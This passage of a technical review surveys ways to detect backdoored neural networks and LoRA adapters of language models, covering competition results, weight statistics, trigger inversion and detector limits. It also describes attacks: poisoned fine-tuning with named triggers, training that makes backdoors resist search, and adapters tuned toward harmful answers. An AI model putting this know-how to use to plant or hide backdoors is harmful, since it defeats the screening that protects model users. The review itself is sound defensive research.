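| 16, game playing, varied layouts | 296 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

Weight statistics did very well on two malware rounds and poorly on a third, so subject matter alone doesn't determine how hard a round is. The AUC of 0.72 for round 18 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way if half of the 48 test models were clean. The detector's cross-entropy in that round was 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than assigning 50% to every model.

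The method's main advantage is speed. In six of the seven rounds, it processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. The object detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many matrices.

The institute's team found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model with a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, so a backdoor can spread thinly over them, while a backdoor in a small model working at its limit has to change a few weights a lot. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question answering, where their method did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make tampering more conspicuous by using models no larger than the task requires.

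Spare capacity may be only part of the explanation. A larger model also yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. The comparison also mixed architectures, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some than in others. An inspector could fix a shortage of examples by adding more training models, but this would not help if spare capacity had made the backdoor's trace too faint to detect.

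### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues asked whether summary statistics were necessary at all. Their classifier uses individual weights as features, and they trained a separate one for each architecture:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's, if the models share a reference.
2. Divide each matrix of differences by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that best predict the labels of models left out of the training.
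4. Within those matrices, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose values best separate clean from backdoored models.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 values by a coefficient, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability.

Subtraction alone does not affect whether a linear classifier can separate the two groups, because it shifts all the models by the same amount. It helps when combined with the second step, division. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights of two models in the same pattern, but twice as far in one as in the other. After subtraction and division, the two models look identical, so the classifier can use the pattern regardless of its size. Without subtraction, the divisor would mostly reflect the spread of the original weights. On round 15, the full method had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 without the reference model.

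The fourth step is risky when labelled models are scarce, because with tens of millions of weights and only a few dozen models, many weights will separate the two groups by chance. Huster and colleagues found that they generally needed about 50 training models. Round 9 had only about 23 for each of its nine combinations of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When they added the published test models to the training data, the average AUC on the holdout set was 0.77.

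The method failed on round 13, with an AUC of 0.52. The training models in that round had different distributions and triggers from the test models, and Huster and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to such major changes. It worked better with a smaller change in their own experiment on pictures of clothing. After they sorted the weights, classifiers trained on one type of trigger and tested on another had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00.

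Sorting the weights of each matrix in increasing order makes models trained from scratch comparable. The internal units of a layer have no natural order, so swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Training from a random start can produce any of these orders, so the five-hundredth weight in one model need not correspond to the five-hundredth in another. After sorting, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3), though the original positions are lost.

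Models fine-tuned from the same reference model keep its weight order, so their weights can be compared directly. This is the main reason they were easier to inspect through weight analysis. Reese and colleagues add that models trained from scratch vary more and have no common original for the inspector to subtract. The testers trained models from scratch where they could, to make the task harder, but lacked the resources to do so for large models.

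Sorting reduced the gap considerably. On vision models trained from scratch for another competition, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one architecture and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On fine-tuned models, it lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80, because the positions it discarded were informative. An inspector therefore needs to know whether a model was trained from scratch or fine-tuned before choosing the method. Most models in public repositories are fine-tuned from others, and the adapter detectors in the next section depend on that.

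### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an input that would activate a backdoor in the suspect model. For an image classifier, the inspector starts with clean pictures from one class, such as stop signs, and picks another class as the possible target, such as speed limit signs. A program places a random patch on the pictures and runs the model on them. It then calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of "speed limit", and adjusts the pixels to raise that probability. It repeats this many times, with a penalty for large patches.

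A big enough patch will fool almost any classifier, so the evidence of a backdoor is how small the patch is and how reliably it works. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, searches for a patch for each class and checks whether any is abnormally small. A backdoor makes such a small patch possible because the model has already learned to respond to one.

The search is slow because a classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of source and target classes, and the right pair may look unpromising at first. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the true target was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation. A team from Purdue University and its partners wrote K-Arm, which works mostly on the classes whose patches are small or shrinking fast but occasionally returns to the others. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

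Object detection models took longer to scan, because a trigger could affect any of the many boxes a model draws around objects. Existing scanners averaged about 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut this time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the boxes that responded most. It also won round 13, where both kinds of weight analysis did badly.

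Trigger words are hard to search for because a program can't change a word by small amounts, as it can the colour of a pixel. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. This produces a set of likely words, which may not set off the backdoor themselves, so PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Across 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it had an AUC of around 0.9.

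For large language models, the same group switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the planted response. Their detector, BAIT, appends a candidate first word to many ordinary prompts and finds the most probable next word, then the one after that. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, so if one sequence remains highly probable across all the prompts, the model has probably learned it as a fixed response. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 language-model round, and later matched that score on a revised version of the round without any tuning.

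This result is impressive, but the task was narrow. The test set had 12 models, and the planted responses were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor whose response varies with the prompt, such as one that makes a model condescending, has no fixed sequence for a detector to find. That may be why Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem despite two perfect scores in that round.

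Reese and colleagues list some methods with trigger inversion that don't reconstruct a trigger. For example, SRI's detector for the game-playing rounds measured how much small changes in what an agent sees would alter its choices and its estimates of success. A clean agent facing lava showed strong signs of avoiding it, and a backdoored one didn't. After training on round 14, this detector had an AUC of 0.98 on the new layouts of round 16.

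Trigger inversion needs fewer labelled models than weight analysis and produces a candidate trigger that a reviewer can test. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew, and found that it worked better than weight analysis on models trained from scratch. But it has to assume a form for the trigger, and it struggles with triggers that are large, variable or natural-looking. An attacker can also train a backdoor to resist the search. A team including researchers from Indiana University designed a training method for this, called GRASP, which makes inputs close to the trigger provide little information about which changes would lead to it.

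### Backdoors built to evade detection

A separate contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 used backdoors designed to defeat detectors, which most TrojAI backdoors were not. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 3,000 image classifiers for its detection track, half of them backdoored, as they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). They started each backdoored network from a clean one and penalised it during training for differing from the clean networks. They also trained it to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

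This worked against three well-known detection methods, which had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, but the three winning teams all scored above 0.99. The first-place team, Exness, computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple models on them, much as the TrojAI teams did.

In another track, contestants tried to build backdoors that three baseline detectors would miss. One detector did no better than guessing on the networks they submitted, even though it had trained on examples of them. The organisers then trained 1,000 new networks with one of the winning attacks and invited contestants to detect the backdoors. Two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00, while the baseline detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60.

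Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading current detectors doesn't guarantee evading future ones, and that planting a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights may be difficult. The results support this for small image classifiers when the defender has labelled examples of the attack. The winning detectors in both contests were classifiers trained on such examples. An inspector has no such examples if the attacker uses a private method, and is then closer to the position of the baseline detectors.

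The contest also showed that a detector can rank models almost perfectly while giving a reviewer little help in locating the trigger. In a further track, contestants had to mark where a planted trigger would appear in an image. The best team's marked areas overlapped the true ones by only 28% (shared area divided by combined area).

### Detectors tuned to one round

Reese and colleagues tested how well detectors carried over between rounds by running the entries from three rounds on the other rounds' models. All three rounds were about classifying images, so this was a mild test, but most entries still did worse outside their own round. One team's December 2020 detector, for example, did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. One group, which included the Purdue researchers, improved with each round, and some of its February 2021 entries also did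 well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones.

They also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round. The same group's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, which is a clear sign of overfitting. Its next entry did worse on the training models and better on the other sets. Scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have exploited the leaderboard through repeated submissions.

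A further analysis varied the properties of the models. Many detectors tolerated a change of architecture or source dataset, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a serious weakness for screening, because the people who upload models choose all of these settings. Khilar's detector was similarly sensitive to unfamiliar training recipes.

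### Backdoors that often fail

The testers accepted a backdoored model into a round only if the trigger worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. A real attacker may accept a much lower success rate, because a trigger that works one time in five can still do damage if thousands of people use the model, and the attacker can plant it with fewer poisoned examples.

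Reese and colleagues used rejected models to test this. For the 2023 question-answering round, they collected models whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where entry required more than 0.75. The detectors performed almost as well on these models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. For the language-model round, they took the four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing.

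Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but enough to show that a detector with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can do worse on weak ones. The contrast between the rounds also makes it hard to predict, without testing, how a given detector will handle weak backdoors.

### Natural trojans and the meaning of a false positive

Reese and colleagues also studied natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts mentioned earlier. In one example, a classifier of aerial photographs learns that schools usually have a football pitch nearby and military bases usually don't. Someone who wanted to hide a base could build a pitch next to it.

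To see whether such weaknesses cause false alarms, the testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean test models in the first twelve rounds, or 7.3%. The share varied from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. In several rounds, these models had gone through unusually strong adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool a model to make it more robust. In round 5, half of the misclassified models came from one of eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

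Detectors from different teams therefore tended to fail on the same kinds of clean model, so checking results with a second team's detector might remove fewer false alarms than one would hope. But the testers didn't establish that these 126 models contained real weaknesses. The detectors may simply not have been developed on datasets like these.

A second experiment looked for the weaknesses directly by searching for patches that would make the round 11 traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. With small patches on the sign itself, like the planted triggers, typical success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models. In backdoored models, the search found patches that worked more than 80% of the time, and many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attacked sign had a planted trigger, 73% of patches this successful produced the same wrong answer as the trigger.

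Reese and colleagues conclude from this that planted triggers form a distinct class and that natural weaknesses did not distort the scores. That is reasonable for round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean models was among the commonly misclassified ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about rounds 5 and 9, where the share was 10% or more. In object detection, planted triggers and natural weaknesses were less distinct. Clean models often had patches that worked more than 50% of the time, and ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

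To separate natural triggers from planted ones, Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, finds the internal features that distinguish two classes and checks whether a suspected trigger relies on the same ones. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto the other's photograph will change the answer even in an unmodified model. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%, depending on the round.

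Natural trojans make false positives harder to define. The TrojAI labels record what the testers did to a model, so a flag on a clean model counts as an error even if the detector has found a shortcut that an attacker could use. That rule is right for someone investigating tampering, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know about the shortcut regardless of its cause, so for them the flag is correct. A false positive rate is therefore meaningful only with a statement of what the detector is supposed to find. This definition can matter a great deal when planted backdoors are rare, because natural weaknesses may greatly outnumber them.

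### From a competition to a repository

AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the competition scores don't show what share of an inspector's flags would be correct. The false positive rate would help, but even the largest TrojAI test set had only 252 clean models. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper confidence bound), which would mean about 12,000 false alarms in a population of a million. The test set for the language-model round had about six clean models, which raises the bound to 39%.

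Pooling the rounds would give a larger sample, but it still wouldn't be representative of a model repository. The clean models came from the same laboratories as the backdoored ones, and within a round they were trained for similar tasks. A repository also contains merged models, quantised copies and models without refusals. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can change the distribution of weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

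The need for labelled examples is another obstacle. If a weight classifier needs about 50 training models per architecture, someone has to build those models, including backdoored ones, for each architecture in the repository. They also have to guess the kinds of backdoor that attackers will use.

Trigger inversion avoids some of that work but takes far longer per model. At ten minutes each, a million models would take one machine 19 years. The Peraton and Indiana University team proposes using weight analysis as a first pass, then trigger inversion to check the models it flags. For the 10,940 models flagged in the earlier example, the second pass would take 76 days.

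## Experiments that read only the weights of fine-tuned language models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) estimates that users have uploaded hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters to sites such as Hugging Face. In most of the experiments below, modified models have a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, and clean models were fine-tuned without one.

Repositories have good reasons to want a test that doesn't run the suspect model. Running it takes a graphics processor and a set of prompts, and ordinary prompts are unlikely to set off an unknown trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) add in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that a model may hide its behaviour if it can recognise an evaluation. Weight analysis is also much faster. One of Lelle's statistics takes less than a second per adapter on a single processor core, so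 a million adapters would take under twelve days, whereas a ten-minute trigger search on each would take 19 years.

### Five statistics of an adapter's update

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a few directions to dominate the weight difference in a backdoored adapter, because a rule such as "output HACKED after this trigger" is much simpler than an ordinary task.

Their detector reads the attention matrices of one layer, the 21st. Attention is the part of a layer that passes information between tokens, and it has four matrices: query, key, value and output. For each of them, the weight difference is ΔW = B × A, where B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices. The adapters had a width of 16, so each ΔW has at most 16 singular values above zero, σ₁ (the largest) to σ₁₆. The program calculates them from a 16-by-16 matrix that has the same nonzero singular values, which avoids decomposing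 the full matrix. It then computes five statistics:

- **Largest singular value:** σ₁
- **Size** (the Frobenius norm): √(σ₁² + … + σ₁₆²)
- **Concentration:** E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)
- **Entropy:** H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- **Kurtosis:** the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest.

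The two small matrices from the first section have the same size, 0.5, but different shapes. The first has singular values of 0.5 and 0, which give a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. The second has singular values of 0.4 and 0.3, which give a concentration of 0.57 and an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two values. If backdoors are narrow, they should look more like the first matrix.

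Each adapter's signature consists of 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four matrices. The program standardizes each number using its mean and standard deviation among the training adapters, then fits a logistic regression that gives each adapter a score between 0 and 1.

The program sets the threshold using adapters it left out of the fitting. If all the backdoored adapters score above all the clean ones, it puts the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between them. Otherwise, it picks the threshold with the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

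That second rule is a poor choice for a repository because it gives the true positive rate and the false positive rate the same importance. In the population of a million models with 1,000 modified, raising the true positive rate by one percentage point adds 10 detections, while raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 9,990 false alarms.

### A perfect score on three base models

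Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with a separate detector for each. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 more of each kind. The clean calibration adapters came from eight datasets, including ones for mathematics, coding and question answering. The backdoored adapters responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of their training examples were poisoned.

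All three detectors classified all 100 of their test adapters correctly. They raised no false alarms on the 50 clean adapters, but that is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, so the result shows only that the detectors recognise new examples of the attacks they were calibrated on.

No single statistic was enough. When the researchers used each one alone, the largest singular value and the size were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis reached 0.75 to 0.98, and the best of the three was different for each base model. A statistic has the same AUC here whether backdoored adapters score higher or lower. The researchers ignored direction because it can flip between models, which casts doubt on the idea that backdoors always make an update narrower.

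The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of separation that ranges from 0 to 1, adapters on layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, while those on layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74. Changing the adapter's width made much less difference.

The researchers could partly read the planted response in the Llama adapters. They took the strongest direction of the update to layer 21's output matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. With 5% poisoning, the first token from the "HACK" family came about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, the list usually contained none, as with clean adapters.

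This supports the idea of a narrow trace, but a backdoor that produces a fixed output such as "HACKED" is the kind most likely to leave one. The adapters also changed only one layer, so the whole backdoor had to fit into four matrices.

### A study in which size was the signal

Lelle found nearly the opposite pattern in a study of 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which smuggle instructions into a model's input. Only four adapters were clean. The other 30 were trained on 546 honest examples and between 15 and 24 poisoned ones, which taught them to call any prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

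Each adapter changed 196 matrices across all 28 layers. Lelle computed the size of each change, divided it by the square root of the number of entries in the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. This standard deviation alone separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

The margin was very thin. The clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap of 0.010 is about a third of the spread of the clean scores (0.028), though Lelle describes it as about ten times that spread.

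The separation is unlikely to be luck. If the statistic had nothing to do with backdoors, the chance of all four clean adapters ranking at one end would be about 1 in 23,000. Lelle tried 19 statistics, so the probability that at least one would do this by chance is at most about 1 in 1,200.

The threshold is much less certain than the signal. Lelle set it at the highest score among four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher, so the expected false positive rate is 20%, or about 200,000 false positives in a population of a million. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and that more clean adapters could raise the threshold.

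### The same statistic at 7 billion parameters

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.645. The highest AUC among the other reported statistics was 0.697, for the average size of the changes to the feed-forward matrices (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time). With a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, that statistic caught 9 of the 19 backdoored ones.

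The backdoors were no weaker in the 7B model, which needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B model. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time at 7B, compared with 31% at 1.5B. Some of the 7B adapters had as few as three poisoned examples and hardly responded to the trigger, but these adapters alone don't explain the low AUC. Even the 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average score of 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the clean adapters.

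At 7B, random variation between training runs was larger than the effect of the poison. Each run starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00 regardless of how many poisoned examples they had, and those trained with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning shifted the average score by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores at 1.5B, but by only 0.26 at 7B.

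More clean adapters would therefore give a better estimate of the threshold but wouldn't separate the two groups any better. The result agrees with the TrojAI finding that weight analysis gets harder as models grow. However, Lelle tested only one attack on two sizes of one model family, and used single statistics rather than a classifier that combines them.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table shows how well each kind of statistic worked alone. The figures for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are ranges over three base models. A dash means the study reports no figure.

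| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 2–3B | Lelle, 1.5B | Lelle, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the update | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Variation in size between matrices | – | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | – |
| Spectral entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.79–0.98 | – | – |

The disagreement is smaller than Lelle suggests, because some of Lelle's results fit the idea of a narrow trace, which Lelle considers decisively rejected. Entropy also measures how narrow an update is, and it was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the idea predicts, with an AUC of 0.81 overall and 0.92 for the feed-forward matrices. None of these figures is precise, because there were only four clean adapters.

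The two studies do conflict on size, probably in large part because they used different kinds of clean adapters. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task in 200 training steps, so little except the poison and the seed could change their size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight datasets. Some tasks require larger changes than others, and that variation could easily hide an increase of a few percent. A public repository is much more like the second case, so size alone is unlikely to identify poisoned adapters there.

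The studies also examined different parts of the model. In Lelle's backdoored adapters, the feed-forward matrices grew by 1.9% to 2.9% and the attention matrices by only 0.4% to 1.4%. To check which parts mattered, Lelle ran one backdoored adapter while substituting a clean adapter's results in four layers at a time. Substituting results for one type of feed-forward matrix cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to as low as 3%, but for the attention value matrix the rate never fell below 47%. A detector that reads only attention matrices would miss the feed-forward matrices, which this backdoor depended on most.

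Detection may also depend on the planted behaviour. Lelle's backdoor made the adapter give the wrong one of two answers it already used, so the adapter didn't need to learn a new output like "HACKED". Averaging a statistic over 196 matrices can also hide a narrow change in a few of them. *Z-PEFT* (2026) instead computes spectral statistics for each attention head, a subdivision of an attention matrix, on the hypothesis that backdoors make localised changes.

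*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows that the signal can reverse. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The altered ones had no trigger but changed the model's general behaviour. Paul trained some of these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers, but swapped the preferences so that the model learned to favour the harmful or unhelpful answer. Paul made others without training, by writing a direction calculated from the model's internal activity straight into the adapter.

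A classifier trained on spectral statistics perfectly separated the DPO adapters from the clean ones. When Paul tested it on the calculated adapters, its AUC was 0.00. DPO had spread its changes over many directions, while the calculation put them almost entirely into one, so the classifier rated the most concentrated updates as the cleanest.

The reversal is a reason for caution, but the calculated adapters were an extreme case because none of them could still produce coherent text. The perfect score on the DPO adapters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the clean adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and the classifier could have learned to distinguish the two training methods.

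The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids that problem, because they differed only in which preferences Paul swapped. In a first test with six adapters, shape statistics separated the two kinds perfectly, while size statistics had an AUC of 0.275, worse than guessing. Size mainly reflected how long training lasted.

### PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on raw weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network directly on the weight differences rather than on statistics chosen in advance. For Llama-2-7B, the network's input stacks the changes to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers, about a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the input, reduces its size, and further layers classify the adapter as backdoored or not.

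The team also released a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for seven base models. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. When the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor, PEFTGuard was right 98% to 100% of the time. With only 100 labelled adapters for training, its accuracy was still 97% on one of the datasets.

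The results were much worse for unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the four kinds of trigger and tested it on the other three. In eleven of the twelve combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, and a classifier that gave every adapter the same label would have scored 50%. The exception was a classifier trained on sentence structure, which recognised the biblical style 95% of the time.

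The AUCs in these twelve tests were better, from 0.66 to 0.99. The classifiers often scored the backdoored adapters higher than the clean ones, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. An inspector could correct this using only clean adapters, by setting the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them score above it. However, moving the threshold would help little when the AUC is 0.66, and even a high AUC doesn't guarantee many detections at a very low false positive rate.

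Training on three kinds of trigger together, and averaging the weights of three such classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%, which suggests that varied training examples help. This accuracy is still too low for a large repository. If a classifier were right about 95% of modified models and 95% of unmodified ones, and one model in a thousand were modified, only 1.9% of the models it flagged would be modified.

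PEFTGuard also had trouble with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.00 on AdaLoRA adapters, meaning it separated the two groups completely but ranked every backdoored adapter below every clean one. Paul's classifier showed a similar reversal on a new method. Training on AdaLoRA adapters instead gave 100% accuracy.

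An inspector can see an adapter's type and base model, so a repository could keep a separate classifier for each combination. Sun and colleagues note that any change in the input's dimensions requires a new classifier. But the inspector can't see which attack was used, so choosing training examples means guessing what attackers will do.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method needs no backdoored examples, and it produces both a score and a suspected piece of the trigger. It applies to full fine-tunes, whose files contain a complete set of weights. The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base, one of which serves as the reference model.

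The idea is that a model that has learned to watch for a particular token must have changed the matrices that read that token early on. The method asks, for every token in the vocabulary, how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

1. Run the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the lists of numbers that reach each of the early layers. Call the result for one layer x.
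2. Multiply x by the weight difference ΔW of each matrix that reads it, and take the length of the result. The token's raw score is the average of these lengths.
3. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and find the token's mean and standard deviation among them.
4. Convert the raw score into a standard score:

z = (raw score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The method scores each token separately for the attention and feed-forward matrices of each layer, and keeps the token's highest z. It then drops punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. It never runs the suspect model. The first step takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and an inspector can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base model.

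The standard score is essential because some tokens get a high raw score in every fine-tune. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 4.0 in the suspect model, and its scores across clean fine-tunes have a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "Ledger" has a raw score of 1.5, with a clean mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standard score is 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 6. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In three cases, Khilar tried both scores and found the trigger every time with the standard score but never with the raw score.

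Khilar trained the test models to answer questions about capital cities. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Peru and suggest Quito. The model normally answered Lima, but if the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with the user. Khilar paired other prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with honest answers so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special.

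For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing any of these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, each with two or three seeds.

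The trigger's words were also more common in training than the words of any decoy. Of the six prefixes used with "Quartz ledger:", three contained "Quartz" and three contained "ledger", while words such as "tally" and "Basalt" each appeared in one. The method may therefore respond partly to how often an unusual word appeared.

An early experiment by Khilar, using raw scores and the trigger "Zenith protocol:", gives an idea of how much word frequency affects the ranking. "Protocol" ranked 18,686th in a clean fine-tune without the prefixes, 107th in a model trained on the same prefixes with only honest answers, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. The backdoor clearly raised the word's rank, but frequency alone had moved it most of the way up the list. An honest fine-tune that often uses an unusual heading could perhaps cause a false alarm in the same way.

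The score also doesn't show which weights produce the behaviour. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still returned its trigger. A flag is evidence about the training data, and a reviewer has to run the model to find out whether the behaviour is still there. Testing the model with the suggested token is much easier than an open-ended search.

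The models in the main test had at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, about three times the share Lelle needed for a reliable backdoor. Khilar calls performance on larger models the most important open question, which is reasonable given what happened to Lelle's statistic at 7 billion parameters. An attacker who knows Khilar's statistic can also defeat it.

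### False alarms from an unfamiliar training recipe

Khilar's method can also serve as a plain detector, which flags a suspect if its highest z exceeds the highest z among held-out clean models. It produced no false alarms at first, when all the clean models shared the same training recipe. The two false alarms among six clean models, mentioned earlier, came when Khilar varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Both flagged models had trained at a quarter of the usual rate and scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

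The subtraction is the likely cause. A low learning rate changes the weights less, so subtracting the reference model leaves mostly the reference's own changes with the opposite sign. In every clean pair used to define the normal range, the two models' changes are similar in size, so a difference dominated by one model's changes looks abnormal.

Both false alarms disappeared when each model's changes were rescaled to the typical size for clean models before subtracting, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Rescaling also made the scores more comparable. For example, the score of one model trained at double the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

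Lelle's statistic has a similar problem with adapter width. A threshold set on adapters of width 16 flagged every clean adapter of width 32 and missed every backdoored adapter of width 8. Within each width, the statistic perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters. The adapter's configuration file lists its width, so a repository could use a separate threshold for each width. But uploaders often don't publish the learning rate, the number of steps or the training data, so an inspector often can't group models by those settings.

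A detector can raise many false alarms even if few clean models were trained differently from the ones used to build it. Suppose it never flags clean models with a similar training recipe but flags a third of those with a different one. If 3% of a million uploaded models have a different recipe, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, as many as if it had a 1% false positive rate on all clean models.

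Another approach is to vary the training recipe of the adapters used to build the detector. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to screen image-generator adapters for child sexual abuse material. The researchers trained the classifier only on harmless adapters, and randomised the adapters' learning rate, rank, optimiser and captions so that it would be less likely to succeed by recognising one recipe. To test whether a detector could recognise adapters trained on pictures of children, they treated adapters trained on pictures of adults as the hardest clean cases. Backdoor studies could likewise include many recipes and choose clean models that resemble the backdoored ones as closely as possible.

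### The theoretical limit on detection

Better statistics can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no inspector can detect certain planted backdoors in a practical amount of time, even with a complete description of the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of networks, in which even unlimited computing power would barely help the inspector.

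These proofs concern attackers who have more control over a model than someone who fine-tunes it on poisoned examples, and the proofs don't cover ordinary language models. They rule out a detector that works on every possible model, but they don't show that the backdoors in today's repositories are undetectable.

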